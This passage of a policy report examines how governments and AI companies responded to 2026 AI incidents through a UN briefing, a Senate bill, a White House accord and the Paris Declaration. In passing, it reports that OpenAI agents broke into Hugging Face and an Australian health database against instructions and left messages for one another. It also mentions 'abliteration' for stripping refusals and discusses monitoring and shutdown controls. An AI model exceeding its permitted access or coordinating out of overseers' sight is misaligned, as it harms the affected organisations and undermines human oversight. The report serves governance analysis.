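The public knows about the July incident largely because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. Küsters welcomes their openness but calls it a weak foundation for a security regime, and suggests that the Commission create a clear channel for reporting incidents that happen before a model reaches the market. International work on the question is at an early stage. The Future Society (2026), an AI governance think tank, reports that the 2025 Athens Roundtable conference held closed-door sessions on the institutions and infrastructure countries would need to prevent and prepare for serious AI incidents.

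A workable system would probably send different information to different recipients. A company whose systems are at risk needs an immediate warning with enough technical detail to protect itself. Other governments need a short summary in a common format, such as the OECD's form. The full report, including the flaws and the raw transcripts, should go only to the few authorities that can investigate the incident and keep the report secret. The OECD's existing monitor cannot replace the exchange between governments because it collects incidents from the news and so contains only public information.

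California's legislature would have to amend SB 53 to let the state send reports abroad directly. The European Commission needs no new law, because the AI Act already lets it negotiate confidentiality arrangements with Norway, Canada or Kenya. Its president has also signed a call for shared reporting.

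## What companies and other governments agreed to afterwards

The leaders' demand for shared incident reports found support within two days. All four speakers invited to the UN Security Council's discussion of AI and international security on 23 September asked for better reporting or disclosure of AI incidents. A Senate bill, a White House accord and a declaration in Paris followed over the next seven weeks, each covering only some of the leaders' demands.

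### What the Security Council heard

France held the Council's presidency in September and called the meeting. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The Council deals with war and peace, so France had to argue that the subject belonged there. It argued that AI makes knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain, for instance in biology and chemistry (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026).

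Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, made the most far-reaching requests. He asked governments to license frontier AI, agree on what counts as an AI incident and set up a shared system for reporting incidents. Licensing goes beyond the leaders' statement, which calls for tests but doesn't require anyone's permission for release. A common definition would fill a gap in the statement, since the leaders didn't define a "serious" incident.

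Sam Altman of OpenAI said that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe. Taken literally, this condition is stricter than anything in the statement, because it applies before the system exists. But it would mean little unless someone outside the company judged the evidence. Xinhua reports that Altman also asked for common standards, fast and accurate systems for classifying incidents, and secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could warn one another about new vulnerabilities.

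Dario Amodei of Anthropic began with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted common tests, a system for notifying other countries of incidents that matter to global security, and ways for states to assess frontier models and verify that others are keeping their commitments. Verification is probably the hardest of these, because a government would have to let outsiders, perhaps including rivals, check what its companies are training.

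Bengio rejected the companies' argument that competition forces them to hurry, saying, "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can."

*China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026) had reported that two Chinese developers would probably speak as well. But *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a Xinhua report on the meeting, names only Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face as invited speakers. The Council seems to have heard from three American companies and no Chinese ones. The meeting was a briefing and did not bind any company or government.

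### Two American answers

On 24 September, Democratic senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. It would create a permanent AI Safety Board inside the Department of Commerce, with the power to set enforceable standards. Developers would have to give access to a model 45 days before its release and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours in some cases. Fines could reach $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026).

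This bill comes closer than anything else that followed the statement to legally requiring tests before release. Its 45 days would also be an improvement for testers, since OpenAI released Astra only 27 days after its first warning about the model. The fines accumulate at $250,000 a day, so after four days a company would owe as much as California's maximum for a single violation. They are still small by European standards, because they would take more than six years to reach the €600 million that the EU could demand from a company with a turnover of €20 billion. The 30-day deadline for ordinary incidents is twice as long as California's.

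The bill's prospects are poor. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected to it. He has argued for years that heavy regulation would slow American AI companies and help China. The Senate had not scheduled a committee vote by 8 October, and there is no sign that it has held one since. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027. The House draft, the Great American AI Act, would license verification organisations, but Mills notes that it would also suspend state laws on AI development for three years, which could block much of what California, New York and Illinois have enacted.

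President Trump preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September Trump and executives of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which takes its name from the term that Trump wants federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies should establish:

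1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from getting into other people's systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company acts on them.

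Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord has no penalties and does not require companies to publish anything, so an outsider could not tell whether a company had set up the four layers. The companies agreed to meet regularly to work out standards, and the text leaves room for later laws. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

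The accord comes closest to meeting the leaders' demands on independent evaluation, though the phrase "auditor or evaluator" lets a company choose someone who inspects its controls without testing the model. It doesn't require a test before release. Incident reports go to the company's own directors, which doesn't help governments. On the other hand, the accord's first layer expressly covers training, while the leaders left it unclear whether their demands did. The accord also includes Meta, which had refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice.

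The fourth layer, a board committee that hears directly from the people running the controls, may be the most useful. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. The committee is a sensible remedy for that kind of failure, provided its members are willing to overrule the chief executive.

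### The Paris Declaration

Emmanuel Macron, the French president, hosted the next round on 9 November. About 50 people took part, many by video. The resulting declaration welcomes the leaders' statement by name and addresses mostly the same issues, but this time companies signed too.

On testing, developers promised in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promised, "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The words "mandatory" and "pre-deployment" no longer appear, and the two qualifications would let a company keep the evaluation promise without changing what it does.

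In another, stricter-sounding passage, all the signers commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have established or recognised, with independent third-party evaluation. This commitment depends on an authority having set such standards. It could slightly strengthen the AI Act in Europe, but the US federal government has set no binding standards for frontier models.

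The terms on incidents are better. The signers "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of sharing "timely information on serious cyber and AI control incidents". That information would include "other material precursor signals of serious harm", which would cover the messages that OpenAI's agents left for one another in May. Existing laws did not clearly require a report of those messages. But recognizing the value of sharing information is weaker than committing to share it, and the signers agreed only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. They set no deadline and named no recipient for the information.

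Developers also promised ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. The leaders had not asked for this in September. Being able to shut models down would have helped in July only if OpenAI had noticed sooner what its agents were doing. The developers acknowledged the risk of "abliteration", a technique for editing a model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, but they promised nothing specific about it and wanted to preserve the benefits of open-weight models.

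The signers agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a common format and to create a public repository for test methods and results. They also want the network of government institutes to make results easier to compare and more accessible to countries in different regions. These measures may be the most valuable part of the text for Moldova or South Africa, if the repository is created.

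The three texts compare as follows:

| | Senate bill, 24 September | White House Accord, 29 September | Paris Declaration, 9 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Access 45 days before release | Controls during training and deployment, but no required test before release | Evaluation "where appropriate", with no timing |
| Outside scrutiny | AI Safety Board | External auditor or evaluator | Qualified independent evaluators |
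| Incidents | Report within 30 days or 72 hours | Reports to a committee of the company's board | Information sharing, with no deadline |
| Common standards | Set by the board, enforceable | Worked out by the companies | A common framework, still to be written |
| Penalty | Up to $250,000 per violation per day | None | None |
| Status in early December | Not passed | Signed by six companies | Signed, open to others |

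The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists sixteen signers: six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Mistral AI, Cohere, Sakana AI, Synthesia, Domyn and Black Forest Labs). The Dutch version, published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits Sakana AI without explanation. By then, only five of the twenty countries on the September launch list had signed, and Germany, Spain and Kenya were among those that had not.

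The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, took part in the discussion. Google and Meta had signed the White House accord six weeks earlier, so they evidently don't object to voluntary promises in principle. Perhaps they dislike the statement's references to national authorities, or saw no advantage in upsetting the White House. Among American developers of frontier models, OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the accord and the statement.

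CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that the declaration lacks teeth. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that it contains no shared risk limits, so each company still decides how much danger is acceptable. Macron wrote on X on the day of the signing that "everybody" had made commitments on independent evaluation, incident alerts and developers' responsibility, but the United States is not on the list. CeSIA's criticism seems right about testing but is a little harsh on incident reporting, where the signers at least agreed that warning signs matter as well as actual damage.

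### Guterres's deadline, Washington and Beijing

On 23 November António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. He had already asked for such a framework at the General Assembly in September (Xinhua, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026), so the deadline seems to be the main change. It falls almost eleven months after he leaves office, so his successor will have to do most of the persuading.

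The Center on International Cooperation found that 128 of the 194 speakers in that September's debate brought up AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier. That shows interest, but a framework without the United States would leave out the government with the most power over the leading developers.

Trump told the same Assembly that the United States wanted nothing to do with any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, and promised to encourage the technology, "not rein it in". The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that international dialogue must not drift toward "global governance", and that rapid progress was no reason to pause.

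The administration doesn't deny that AI is risky. Trump also said the United States would watch the technology closely and try to lead safely, and the accord shows the White House wants companies to have controls. The disagreement is over who should impose them. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) describes the vice president praising cooperation with AI companies as an alternative to regulating them. This approach has some merit. Developers know their models best, can change safeguards quickly, and lose customers if people stop trusting them. A slow international body might also restrain American companies while others carried on.

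The summer's incidents are a problem for the argument. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to avoid breaking into Hugging Face, and its monitoring raised an alert two weeks beforehand, but staff let the evaluation continue.

In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) argues that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasts even with the position of Chinese leader Xi Jinping. "Isolated" is a slight exaggeration, because Russia's representative also told the Council that each country should decide on its own controls.

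China's stated view is closer to the leaders' call to governments. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council that countries should improve their regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation on AI risks, and align their rules and technical standards. Fu also asked for a stronger voice for developing countries and said AI should not become a game for the rich, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reports that on 24 November, the day after Guterres set the deadline, Fu again described the UN as the main channel for governing technology and warned against "overstretching the concept of national security".

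Some of this serves Chinese interests. The complaints about national security and exclusive "small circles" fit Beijing's objections to American limits on chip exports, and Fu's support for open-source AI suits China because its companies build the best open-weight models. China also has its own candidate for an international institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which Fu called the first intergovernmental organisation for AI. These remarks include no offer to give foreign evaluators access to Chinese models, so China's support for the leaders' first call is much less certain.

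The Center on International Cooperation refers to a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, which could matter more than the speeches. If the two governments do start warning each other about dangerous models, they will be carrying out a form of the shared reporting that the statement calls for, although neither has signed it.

### Too weak, or too early?

The statement's sharpest critics want much more. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the week's calls for coordination but said that the situation needed practical solutions. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, asks every country to:

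- license AI companies, and make them guarantee that a system is safe and controllable before they develop it and again before they release it;
- make companies liable for harm, with criminal liability for executives if the harm is significant;
- halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, above all AI that improves itself;
- exclude companies that can't meet basic safety requirements from the market.

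The last request is the most practical, since a government can act on it on its own. The first, for a guarantee, is the most demanding. No existing test can prove that a frontier model is safe, for the reasons that made Astra so hard to judge, so a strict reading of this request would stop new frontier models for the time being. The institute would probably accept that result, and others openly ask for it. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* reports an appeal for a worldwide halt to frontier AI.

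Supporters of the statement could answer that twenty governments would never have agreed on a moratorium, and that testing and incident reports would provide evidence for stricter measures later. That is reasonable as long as those measures follow. The critics worry that governments will treat the appeal as a substitute for legislation.

Sceptics think that governments are moving too early. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) points out that campaigners wanted a pause in 2023, and that three years later humans are still around and American unemployment is only 4.3%. The article attacks a proposal by Anthropic and was published in June, before the leaders' statement and the break-in at Hugging Face. A low unemployment rate also does not show whether companies can control their models. But the article is right that people have made confident predictions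 of AI disaster before, and regulators who act on the wrong prediction may write rules against the wrong risk.

Delangue, whose company was the victim in July, told the Security Council that science-fiction imagery and talk of AI as if it were a person can frighten the public and should not drive decisions, but Delangue also wants companies to share full records of what their agents do. People who distrust the more lurid warnings can still support the leaders' demand for incident reports, which is partly a demand for better evidence.

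### What the signatories can do about companies abroad

Access to the European market gives the signatories their strongest leverage, because the Commission's powers under the AI Act apply to developers based anywhere. To avoid the rules, a developer has to give up about 450 million potential users. Some companies have done so for particular products. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU a model that could process images, complaining of unpredictable regulation. Both sides can therefore credibly threaten to end access, though the signatories' threat is weakest against models that a company uses only internally.

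Every signatory can set conditions through procurement without creating a new regulator. A health ministry buying an AI system can require an independent evaluation of each new version and prompt notice of serious incidents, and can cancel the contract if the supplier refuses. But one government may be too small a customer to influence a large developer. If it spends €20 million a year with a developer whose turnover is €20 billion, losing the contract would cost the developer 0.1% of its turnover. If all twenty governments spent the same and used the same clause, the developer would risk losing 2%, which its management would notice.

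A buyer also needs an alternative supplier, because a ministry that runs everything on one company's model cannot very convincingly threaten to leave. Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026) reports that in November the Nordic and Baltic digital ministers adopted a joint statement about relying on too few providers for critical digital services.

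The third option is domestic law. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister and one of the signatories, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database. Australia can investigate a break-in on its own territory without a frontier AI law. But criminal laws on hacking usually require intent, which is hard to prove against a company whose agent acted against instructions, and an Australian court may struggle to obtain records from a company in San Francisco. A new law could remove the need to prove intent by making developers responsible for controlling their agents. It could also copy California's duties to publish a safety framework and report incidents, and make them a condition of selling in Australia. Complying would cost developers little because they already follow the same rules in California.

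The Netherlands has unusual leverage because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government controls their export. Using those controls to enforce AI testing would hurt chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea long before it affected a developer in California, so the Dutch government seems very unlikely to try.

By early December, no signatory appears to have passed a law to meet the statement, though eleven weeks is very little time for legislation. The follow-up so far has been diplomatic. Five of the twenty countries signed the Paris Declaration, and Norway made its agreement with Britain. Norway will also make the safety of frontier AI its main subject when it chairs Nordic-Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027. Six of the eight countries in that group were on the launch list. The other two, Sweden and Lithuania,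 are EU members and could still add their names.
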